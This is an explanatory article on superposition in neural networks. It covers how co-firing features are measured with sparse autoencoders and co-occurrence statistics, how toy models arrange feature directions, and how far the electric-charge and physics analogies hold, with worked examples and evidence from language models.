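# Geometric and physics-style models of features that fire together in neural networks

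## What does it mean for features to fire together?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation vector at every layer. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these numbers represent, describe each vector as a mixture of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog".

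Only some features are active on any one token, and their combinations are not random. Some features regularly appear together, some rarely do, and a few appear with almost all the others. Researchers have described these patterns with models borrowed from geometry and physics, such as vectors that repel each other like electric charges, graphs with clusters and hubs, coupled magnets, and states that settle into basins. These models can fit the patterns well, but it is harder to tell whether a good fit also reveals the mechanism behind them. Answering that question first requires a definition of "fire together" that lets researchers count when it happens.

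### Features as directions

The simplest account gives each feature a direction in the space of activation vectors. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation vector is the weighted sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d .$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that an activation vector decomposes into features that can each be understood on their own, and the second is that each feature corresponds to a direction. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activation vector must be a sum of their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength.

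The standard illustration of additivity comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", though several later papers pointed out that the match is only rough. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on images. They passed a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both through a vision network. The sum of the activation vectors for the two separate pictures was close to the vector for the combined picture. Ten further examples gave a statistically significant effect in the network's activations and none in the raw pixels. This is a direct test of additivity, though on a small sample.

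Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three and lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular.

### Superposition, and why it makes co-firing expensive

A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap.

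The price is interference. Suppose all directions have length one and a later layer reads feature $i$ by projecting the activation vector onto $w_i$. The result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The terms after $f_i$ are interference. Each is the product of an overlap and an activity, so it is zero if the two directions are perpendicular or feature $j$ is inactive.

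*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features, each on or off, share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The decoder uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are correct when at most one feature is on. When both are on, they cancel, so $h$ is zero and the decoder reads both as off.

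So all of the error comes from co-activation. With $p = 0.01$, both features are active in one input in 10,000, and the decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of $p$, while sharing the dimension gives $2p^2$, so sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. The ReLU is essential, because the best purely linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance, however rare the features are.

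The example assumes that features are independent, but real features are not. If its two features always occurred together, the shared dimension would be useless. A network in superposition can therefore benefit from arranging its feature directions according to how features occur together, and most of the geometric models start from this idea.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the researcher chooses the features. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first one out of a few pieces from a large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder computes a long list of activities $z$ and a decoder turns them back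 into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The $W$s are learned matrices and the $b$s learned offsets. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

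$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activities multiplied by $\lambda$, a penalty that pushes most latents to zero on any given token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) still uses this two-part loss.

The penalty also shrinks every activity towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK autoencoder, which drops the penalty from the loss and instead keeps the $k$ largest activities and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ chosen by the researcher. Because $k$ is fixed, one latent can only enter the active set if another stays out, so the firings of TopK latents cannot all be independent, whatever the text. With tens of thousands of latents, the effect on a typical pair is tiny.

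Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations, and counts of latent firings miss whatever is in the rest.

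Templeton and colleagues call these units "features". Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who counted co-firing in two smaller language models, call them "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the language model itself represents. The distinction matters for co-activation because latents may not match the model's features, especially when those features occur together. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a match. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no interesting structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on synthetic data, the share of features an autoencoder recovers drops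 sharply as co-occurrence approaches a critical level.

*Broken Latents* uses a toy experiment to show that counting how often latents fire together can be misleading. The data contain a "parent" feature and a "child" feature that never occurs without it, on perpendicular directions. After training, the latent that tracks the parent fires only when the parent is present and the child is absent. A researcher who counted firings would find that this latent never fires when the child is present, even though the child feature always occurs with the parent feature.

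### Counting co-activation

Counting how often latents fire together requires a threshold above which a latent is "active". Clarke and colleagues use an activity of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small, and *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 for Gemma-2-2b. For any pair of latents, a table of four counts then shows how often both are active, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Here is an invented example for latents A and B on 10,000 tokens.

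| | B active | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| A silent | 50 | 9,750 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The joint frequency is the share of tokens on which both are active: 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5 per cent.

The conditional probability depends on which latent we condition on. B is active on 50 of A's 200 tokens, so $P(B \mid A) = 0.25$. A is active on 50 of B's 100 tokens, so $P(A \mid B) = 0.5$.

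Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the joint frequency with what independence would give. The base rates are 2 per cent and 1 per cent, so independent latents would coincide on 0.02 per cent of tokens, or two tokens in the sample. The observed 50 is 25 times as many, and

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(A, B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} = \log_2 25 \approx 4.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables. With $n_{11}$ for the tokens where both are active, $n_{00}$ for those where neither is, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ for the other two cells,

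$$\phi = \frac{n_{11} n_{00} - n_{10} n_{01}}{\sqrt{200 \cdot 9{,}800 \cdot 100 \cdot 9{,}900}} = \frac{50 \cdot 9{,}750 - 150 \cdot 50}{1{,}392{,}982} \approx 0.34 .$$

Two related measures in the literature are Jaccard similarity, which divides the joint count by the number of tokens on which at least one latent is active (50/250, or 0.2), and the overlap coefficient, which is the larger of the two conditional probabilities.

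These measures can rank the same pairs quite differently. The next table compares the pair above with three other invented pairs, again on 10,000 tokens.

| Pair | Active tokens | Both active | Expected if independent | $P(B \mid A)$ | Phi | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair above | 200 and 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 4.6 |
| Two very common latents | 3,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
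| Two very rare latents | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.3 |
| A pair that never coincides | 200 and 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.01 | −∞ |

Joint frequency ranks the common latents as by far the closest pair, even though they are nearly independent. PMI ranks the rare latents first because they share a single token. Phi is steadier, but the base rates limit its maximum. With base rates of 1 and 2 per cent, phi could not exceed 0.70 even if B never fired without A.

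In the last row, the two latents never fire together, yet phi is only slightly below zero, while PMI is minus infinity. Neither value is much use, because with two coincidences expected, independent latents would show none in about one out of seven samples of this size. Showing that two rare latents avoid each other takes far more data than showing that they fire together more often than chance.

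Whether two latents count as co-active also depends on the unit of text. Clarke and colleagues count them if they fire on the same token, while Li and colleagues count them if both fire anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. A latent for opening quotation marks and a latent for closing ones would rarely be co-active by the first criterion but often would be by the second.

### Pointing the same way, firing at the same time

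Two features can be "close" because their directions are similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, or because they are active on the same tokens. These two senses are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

Suppose an "animal" feature has direction $(1, 0)$ and a "dog" feature has direction $(0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is zero. But dogs are animals, so the dog feature never fires without the animal feature. If the animal feature fires 2 per cent of the time and the dog feature 1 per cent, their phi coefficient is 0.70, the highest value possible at those rates.

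Suppose a "Monday" feature has direction $(1, 0)$ and a "Tuesday" feature has direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, but if each fires only on its own word, they are never active on the same token. A network can still read "Monday" correctly. Projecting onto the "Monday" direction gives 1 on a Monday token and 0.8 on a Tuesday token, and subtracting 0.8, applying a ReLU and multiplying by five turns these into 1 and 0. The overlap is harmless because the features never fire together. If both were active at once, the same readout would return 5 instead of 1.

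In vision models, the overlap between directions across a whole dictionary can be a poor guide to the overlap between those that fire together. Costa, Fel and colleagues, in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), built an autoencoder that picks its latents one at a time. It finds the best-fitting direction, subtracts that contribution and searches again in what is left. They then measured how strongly one decoder direction can overlap with a group of others. The new autoencoder had more overlap than standard ones across the whole dictionary, but less among the latents that were active together on an input.

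In practice, the two kinds of closeness are correlated. Li and colleagues found that latents of Gemma-2-2b with similar decoder directions also tend to have higher phi, though this tendency is weaker in the model's earliest layer than in the middle. Because the two kinds of closeness are distinct, their correlation needs an explanation.

### What there is to explain

One recurring pattern in the literature is clustering. Clarke and colleagues compared how often latents fired together with the product of their base rates, which is the rate for independent latents. Most latents were close to independent, but a small fraction formed groups that fired together more often than expected by chance.

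A hub is a latent with strong links to unusually many others. A latent can look like a hub just because it fires often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, studies latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is often enough to share tokens with nearly every other latent. A hub in raw counts may therefore disappear under PMI, which adjusts for how often each latent fires.

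Finally, some features stay apart, again either in when they fire or in direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders and found that, at intermediate widths, the autoencoders arranged features in antipodal pairs, with two features on exactly opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example above. This arrangement causes little reconstruction error only if the paired features seldom fire together, but it does not show that they never do.

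### Three functions called energy

Physical models of these patterns usually include an energy, a function that gives each configuration a number, with low values favoured in some way. In this field, "energy" can mean any of three functions, each defined on different things.

Sometimes the energy is the training loss, and a configuration is a complete setting of the network's weights. Elhage and colleagues use the analogy this way when they describe "energy level"-like jumps during training. A low point is a set of weights that performs well on average over the training data. It describes how the feature directions are arranged, and the same weights produce every firing pattern in the trained network.

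Elsewhere the configuration is a firing pattern $s$, a list of which units are on and which are off, and the energy is its negative log-probability, $E(s) = -\ln P(s)$, up to a constant. The Ising model, originally a model of magnets, builds such a function from pairwise couplings. For latents A and B in the first table, the energies are 0.03 for both silent, 4.2 for A alone, 5.3 for B alone and 5.3 for both together. A low-energy pattern here is just a common one, and the most common is silence. The joint pattern is tied with B alone for the highest energy, even though A and B fire together 25 times as often as chance predicts.

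The remaining use comes from dynamics. It applies when a network's state changes step by step under a fixed rule and some quantity never rises. For example, if the rule halves a number $x$ at each step, $x^2$ falls to a quarter of its previous value, and $x$ approaches zero from any starting value. A low point of such a quantity can be an attractor, a state the system returns to after a small push.

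The counts show how common a firing pattern is, but not whether it is stable. They don't record which tokens followed which, so shuffling the 10,000 tokens would change neither the table nor any log-probability computed from it. Testing whether a state is stable requires disturbing it and tracking what happens next.

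## Why do some features spread apart as if they repelled each other?

In small networks with more features than dimensions, training often leaves the feature directions at the corners of triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra, much as electric charges spread out over the surface of a ball. The training loss corresponds to the energy of the charges, so the analogy describes how feature directions come to be spaced and only indirectly which features fire on a given token. These small networks are simple enough that we can write down the loss and see where the apparent repulsion comes from.

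### The toy model

The model comes from Elhage and colleagues. It takes a list $f$ of $n$ feature strengths, compresses it into an activation vector $h = Wf$ with only $m$ dimensions, and tries to restore the original list:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions $w_i$, and $b$ is the bias, a learned list of offsets. Because the same matrix encodes and decodes, the network reconstructs feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $w_i$, adding $b_i$ and applying the ReLU. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

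When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, sparsity affects how many it represents and how it arranges them. If every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs. At 90 per cent, the network represents all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, it keeps only the top two at any sparsity.

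To isolate the switch between these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and one dimension, then varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network can drop either feature or store both in opposite directions. For equally important on-off features, sharing the dimension wins whenever each is active less than half the time. Unequal importance moves that limit. If each feature is on with probability $p$ and the second has importance $I$ relative to the first, dropping the second costs $Ip$ and sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$. For $I$ up to 1, sharing is cheapest as long as

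$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}.$$

For a second feature with a tenth of the importance, the limit is about 0.09.

At the limit the two loss curves cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Elhage and colleagues found the same boundary in a calculation for their own data and in trained networks. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduced the two-feature case exactly and the boundary in larger networks statistically, but did not cover the polygons and polyhedra.

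### One active feature at a time

When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one. Suppose that only feature $i$ is active, with strength 1, that the bias is zero and that all features matter equally. The activation vector is then $w_i$ itself. The readout for feature $i$ is $|w_i|^2$ and should be 1. The readout for any other feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)$ and should be 0. Adding up the squared errors over all choices of $i$ gives

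$$L_1 = \sum_i \left(1 - |w_i|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 .$$

The first sum rewards the network for representing a feature at full length. The second penalizes every pair of feature directions less than 90 degrees apart, counting each pair twice, once with each feature as the active one.

Five features in a plane can be arranged as a regular pentagon of unit vectors. Neighbours are then 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.309$, while all other pairs are 144 degrees apart and add nothing to the loss. The five neighbouring pairs, each counted twice, give a loss of $10 \times 0.309^2 \approx 0.955$. This is slightly lower than the loss from dropping one feature and arranging the other four as a square, which is exactly 1 because the square has no positive overlaps and the missing feature adds 1.

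The loss is lower if the vectors can shrink. With squared length $s$, it becomes $5(1-s)^2 + 0.955\,s^2$, which has a minimum of about 0.80 at $s \approx 0.84$. The network's output for every feature is then a little too low, but the features interfere with each other less.

Without the ReLU, negative overlaps would add as much to the loss as positive ones. Storing two features as opposite unit vectors on a line would then add 2 to the loss, while dropping one of them would add only 1. This is why the linear network never lowers its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions.

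The zero bias matters because a negative bias can remove the loss. If the pentagon's vectors have a squared length of 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, a feature active at strength 1 has an output of exactly 1 and its neighbours have outputs of exactly 0. If features always had strength 1 and never fired together, a suitable bias could separate any number of directions around the circle. In the actual data, strengths vary, and a bias of −0.447 would erase every feature weaker than about 0.31. Features also sometimes fire together. Trained pentagons therefore have a small negative bias and slightly longer vectors, and some pressure to spread out remains.

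### How far the charge analogy goes

The Thomson problem is to find the arrangement of a given number of equal electric charges on a sphere that minimises their electrostatic energy, the sum over all pairs of one divided by the distance between them. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that $L_1$ resembles this problem. If a fixed number of features have unit length, the rest have length zero and the bias is zero, then the first sum in $L_1$ is constant. This leaves a set of points on a sphere and a penalty for each pair that is too close. They called this a generalised Thomson problem with "a slightly unusual energy function".

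The penalty in $L_1$ is zero for any two feature directions at least 90 degrees apart, whereas charges repel at every distance. Three unit vectors in a plane have zero penalty if the angles between neighbors are (120, 120, 120), (90, 90, 180) or (100, 120, 140) degrees. Three charges on a circle of radius 1 have an energy of 1.73 at (120, 120, 120) and 1.91 at (90, 90, 180), and they would always move to the 120-degree arrangement.

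Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, and divided the number of dimensions by the number of features that each network represented. As they raised the sparsity, this ratio stayed at one half over a wide range, and the features lay in antipodal pairs. This result has no counterpart among charges, and the cut-off helps to explain it. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and $2m$ of them fit only as $m$ mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs. This is the densest packing that adds nothing to $L_1$.

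Yet for three equal features in a plane, Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement. If $L_1$ is the same for this triangle and a lopsided one, the obvious candidate for the difference is the rare input on which two features fire together. Let two of the three unit vectors have an overlap $c$, which is zero or negative, and let both features be on. Each then has an output of $1 + c$ instead of 1, so their joint squared error is $2c^2$. The third feature's output is correctly zero. Summed over the three possible pairs, the error is 1.5 for the equilateral triangle and 2 for angles of 90, 90 and 180 degrees. The charge picture correctly predicts the equilateral triangle but gives the wrong reason. Even spacing is better because it divides the error from co-activation equally among the pairs, and squaring penalizes one large error more than several small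 ones.

All of this assumes that features occur independently. In the toy model, features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Features that often occur together tend to become perpendicular or, if there are too few dimensions for that, to point in similar directions.

### Fractions of a dimension

To see which shapes occur in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. They defined the dimensionality of feature $i$ as

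$$D_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A feature perpendicular to all others has $D_i = 1$. In a unit pentagon each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant ones at 144, so the denominator is $1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5$ and $D_i = 2/5$, which is two dimensions shared by five features.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
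|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In networks with 30 dimensions, the values of $D_i$ clustered at these fractions. Most of the table's shapes are familiar solutions of the three-dimensional Thomson problem, which is odd in a space with 30 dimensions. They appear because the network divides its space into small perpendicular subspaces, with a simple shape in each. For example, five charges on a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle plus an antipodal pair at right angles to it. In the networks, the triangle's features had $D_i = 2/3$ and the pair's had $D_i = 1/2$, rather than the $3/5$ each would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Because the subspaces are perpendicular, each feature can interfere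 only with the few others in its own shape.

$D_i$ describes the geometry but doesn't measure the loss, because it counts negative overlaps as fully as positive ones. For the pentagon, most of the shared part of the denominator comes from the distant vectors, whose negative overlaps add nothing to $L_1$.

Equal features are a special case, and Elhage and colleagues tested what happens to a pentagon when one of its features becomes more or less common. Training moves the other four features away from it if it fires more often, and toward it if it fires less often. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network drops it and the other four form two antipodal pairs. The charge analogy, with frequency as the charge, works quite well until the pentagon breaks up.

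### Jumps during training

The same fractions appear while a network is still learning. Elhage and colleagues followed one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. The dimensionality of many features stayed level for a while and then changed suddenly, with some features trading places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. They likened these jumps to energy levels. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models are made of many such jumps, each too small to see, but they did not test this.

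The analogy with an atom's energy levels is looser than the one with charges, because an atom has no states between its levels. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so a feature passes through the intermediate values of $D_i$, though quickly. Its "levels" are arrangements at which the loss is nearly flat, so training slows down near them.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) maps these arrangements for six features in two dimensions, where they resemble polygons with some features left over. Every jump the paper records lowers the loss and raises the complexity of the solution. A post on the same work, *growth and form in a toy model of superposition*, describes a network that moves through variants of a four-cornered figure to a pentagon.

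The free energy, a quantity from statistical physics, may explain why simpler shapes should come first. For $N$ training examples it is roughly $NL + \lambda \ln N$, where $L$ is the loss of an arrangement and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The complexity term can determine which arrangement has the lowest free energy when there are few examples, but the loss matters more as $N$ grows. The arrangement with the lowest free energy can therefore switch as data accumulate, and the paper reports evidence for some of these switches. These switches depend on the amount of data, whereas jumps during training happen over time, so the two are not necessarily the same process even though they often occur in the same order.

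### What full capacity implies

The list of shapes in the table came from inspecting trained networks. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, derived the division into perpendicular groups from a single condition. Their main tool is the frame operator,

$$F = WW^\top = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top ,$$

an $m \times m$ matrix that records how much squared length the features together place along each direction of the space. Unlike the table of overlaps $W^\top W$, it stays the same if one renumbers the features.

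Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a unit triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. $F$ multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector on the axis by 2, so the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces, with eigenvalues 3/2 and 2. A feature that lies within one eigenspace has dimensionality $D_i = |w_i|^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of that eigenspace. This gives 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair. For a feature that straddles several eigenspaces, the divisor is the average of their eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the feature's squared length in each.

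The dimensionalities $D_i$ of all features cannot add up to more than $m$. Ivanov and colleagues call a network saturated when they add up to exactly $m$, and they proved that in a saturated network every feature lies within a single eigenspace. The proof compares $D_i$ with a second score, $\ell_i = w_i^\top F^{+} w_i$, where $F^{+}$ is the inverse of $F$ on the directions that the features use. The scores $\ell_i$ always add up to the number of dimensions in use, which is at most $m$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $D_i$ is at most $\ell_i$, with equality only if the feature lies within one eigenspace. In a saturated network the two totals are equal, so $D_i$ must equal $\ell_i$ for every feature.

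The features therefore fall into groups, each in its own eigenspace. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so features in different groups cannot interfere. Within a group, the vectors form a tight frame, meaning that together they cover all directions of their subspace equally: $\sum_i w_i w_i^\top = \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix of that subspace. Regular polygons and tetrahedra are tight frames.

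Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 99 per cent. The features' dimensionalities added up to nearly $m$ in all of them. The largest deviations came at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

Saturation does not explain why features spread apart, however. Each vector enters $F$ twice, so reversing its direction changes neither $F$ nor any $D_i$. For example, four unit vectors arranged in a square have $L_1 = 0$. Reversing two neighbouring vectors leaves two features on each of only two directions, so the network cannot distinguish the features in each pair. $L_1$ rises from 0 to 4, but the arrangement is still a saturated tight frame with $D_i = 1/2$ for every feature. The theorem limits how a saturated network can arrange its features, but their separation has to come from the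 loss.

### How many features can fire at once

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) asked which arrangements of features work when many are active together. They kept the toy model's formula but simplified the task. Features are on or off, and the network only has to identify which are on, without recovering their strengths.

Their opening example stores red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three cancel, so a dark red (one third of full red and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). The compression becomes reversible if the colours are sparse, which here means that each uses at most two of the three.

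With many features active, negative overlaps are no longer free, since they can push the reading of an active feature below the threshold. The relevant quantity is therefore the largest overlap of either sign. For $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the Welch bound states that it is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}},$$

or about $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Only equiangular tight frames reach the bound. These are tight frames of unit vectors in which all overlaps have the same size, though not the same sign. The colour triangle is one. The pentagon is not, with overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81.

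By a rough calculation, the bound allows the number of active features to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. If $k$ features are on and every overlap has size $1/\sqrt{m}$, the interference on any readout is at most about $k/\sqrt{m}$, and a threshold can separate "on" from "off" as long as this stays below one half. If the active features are a random selection, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel and many more can be on. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that equiangular tight frames allow recovery of every combination of up to order $\sqrt{m}$ active features, and that nearly tight frames with small overlaps allow recovery of almost every random combination of up to order $m/\log n$. With 10,000 dimensions, $\sqrt{m}$ is 100, but the actual limit also depends on constant factors.

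These theorems show that certain arrangements suffice, but not that training finds them, and a different loss can produce a different arrangement. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a related network to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. When they minimised the squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the others. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect, because high powers penalise a few large errors more than many small ones.

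Each feature switched on its own combination of five to seven neurons, like a codeword, rather than taking a place in a polytope. The particular choice of codewords made little difference. A set designed by hand, with similar lengths and small overlaps, came within about 12 per cent of the trained network's loss. If there is a force between features, its form depends on how training scores errors, and several quite different arrangements can fit it almost equally well.

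### Evidence from language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) made the most direct attempt to find such packing in language models. They first varied how often each feature occurs in a toy model close to the original one. When the network represented all features with some overlap, its loss fell in proportion to $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions. They explain this geometrically, since squared overlaps between many vectors shrink as $1/m$, and so does the interference they cause.

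Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction was the matching row of the output matrix, which converts the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. This avoids relying on the uncertain latents of sparse autoencoders, but it examines only the last step of the model. The rows all have lengths well above zero and far outnumber the model's $m$ dimensions, so they have to overlap. Their mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$ from smaller to larger models, though they did not fit a line because the data were noisy.

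Random directions give the same average, so this result does not show that training has spread the rows apart. Two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly $1/m$. The lowest average that any arrangement can reach is the expression under the root in the Welch bound. For 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is only 2 per cent below the random value, so the average cannot distinguish careful packing from random directions.

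The spread of the overlaps is more informative. All overlaps in an equiangular tight frame have the same size, while those among random vectors vary. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps among well-represented features in their toy models mostly varied much less than those among random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. This is good evidence of organised spacing, but they did not make the comparison for the language models.

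Liu and colleagues also fitted the language models' losses with a term $C/m^{\alpha}$ plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. They found $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the value of 1 that interference predicts. But wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from limited depth may fall at a similar rate, so the exponent is compatible with their explanation but does not rule out others. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) raises the more general difficulty that a calculation for one bottleneck does not describe a deep network from end to end.

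Regular shapes are even harder to find. Other researchers have reported polytopes in language models' representations of categories, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that these differ from the regular ones in the toy model. Ivanov and colleagues have verified saturation only in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and suspected that at least part of it was specific to their toy model.

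## Why do features that fire together sometimes point in similar directions?

The best packings for independent features give every pair the same small overlap, so it makes no difference which feature takes which direction. In the tightest arrangements that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied, that overlap is about 0.03 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. In language models, however, Templeton and colleagues, among others, found that latents with related meanings tend to have similar decoder directions. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in calendar order. If twelve directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, compared with about 0.03 in the tightest packings.

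### What packing leaves out

AI safety organisation Apollo Research's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues from this mismatch that someone who fully understood an activation space could describe it well enough for another person to build a replica that works equally well. The superposition hypothesis provides a list of features, a record of which inputs activate them, and the claim that almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will do. A replica built from this description would put the weekdays in a random order, and a model that relied on their order could not use it. Adding the full matrix of decoder directions to the description would fix the replica, but people can't interpret such a matrix, so it would not count as an explanation.

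The post also cites maps of the decoder directions made with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. These maps are full of structure, but they should look like noise if the list of features contained everything important. The post suggests that circles may only be the easiest cases to notice, because they fit in a plane and researchers already knew them from networks trained on modular addition.

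It leaves open whether the missing theory would add to superposition, replace it or turn out to be many separate explanations. To motivate a replacement, it describes a hypothetical space in which distance measures difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things. An autoencoder might turn these clusters into latents, even though the clusters would be only a by-product of how the space works.

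The post considers a richer version of superposition whose description also includes the correlations between features. If these correlations can put the weekdays in order, explaining the circle requires no new theory of representation. The author would still hesitate to call a huge table of correlations an explanation, but an experiment can settle whether correlations produce the order.

### Interference that helps

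Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model six features in three pairs. The two features in each pair always fired together, but with independent strengths. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged them as a hexagon, with paired features side by side. As the features fired more often, each pair collapsed onto one direction, and the network kept only the sum of the two strengths.

If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the normalised sum $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ carries seven eighths of the pair's mean squared strength, and the normalised difference carries the rest. A network with room for only one of them therefore loses little by keeping the sum and dropping the difference, although it can then no longer tell the two features apart.

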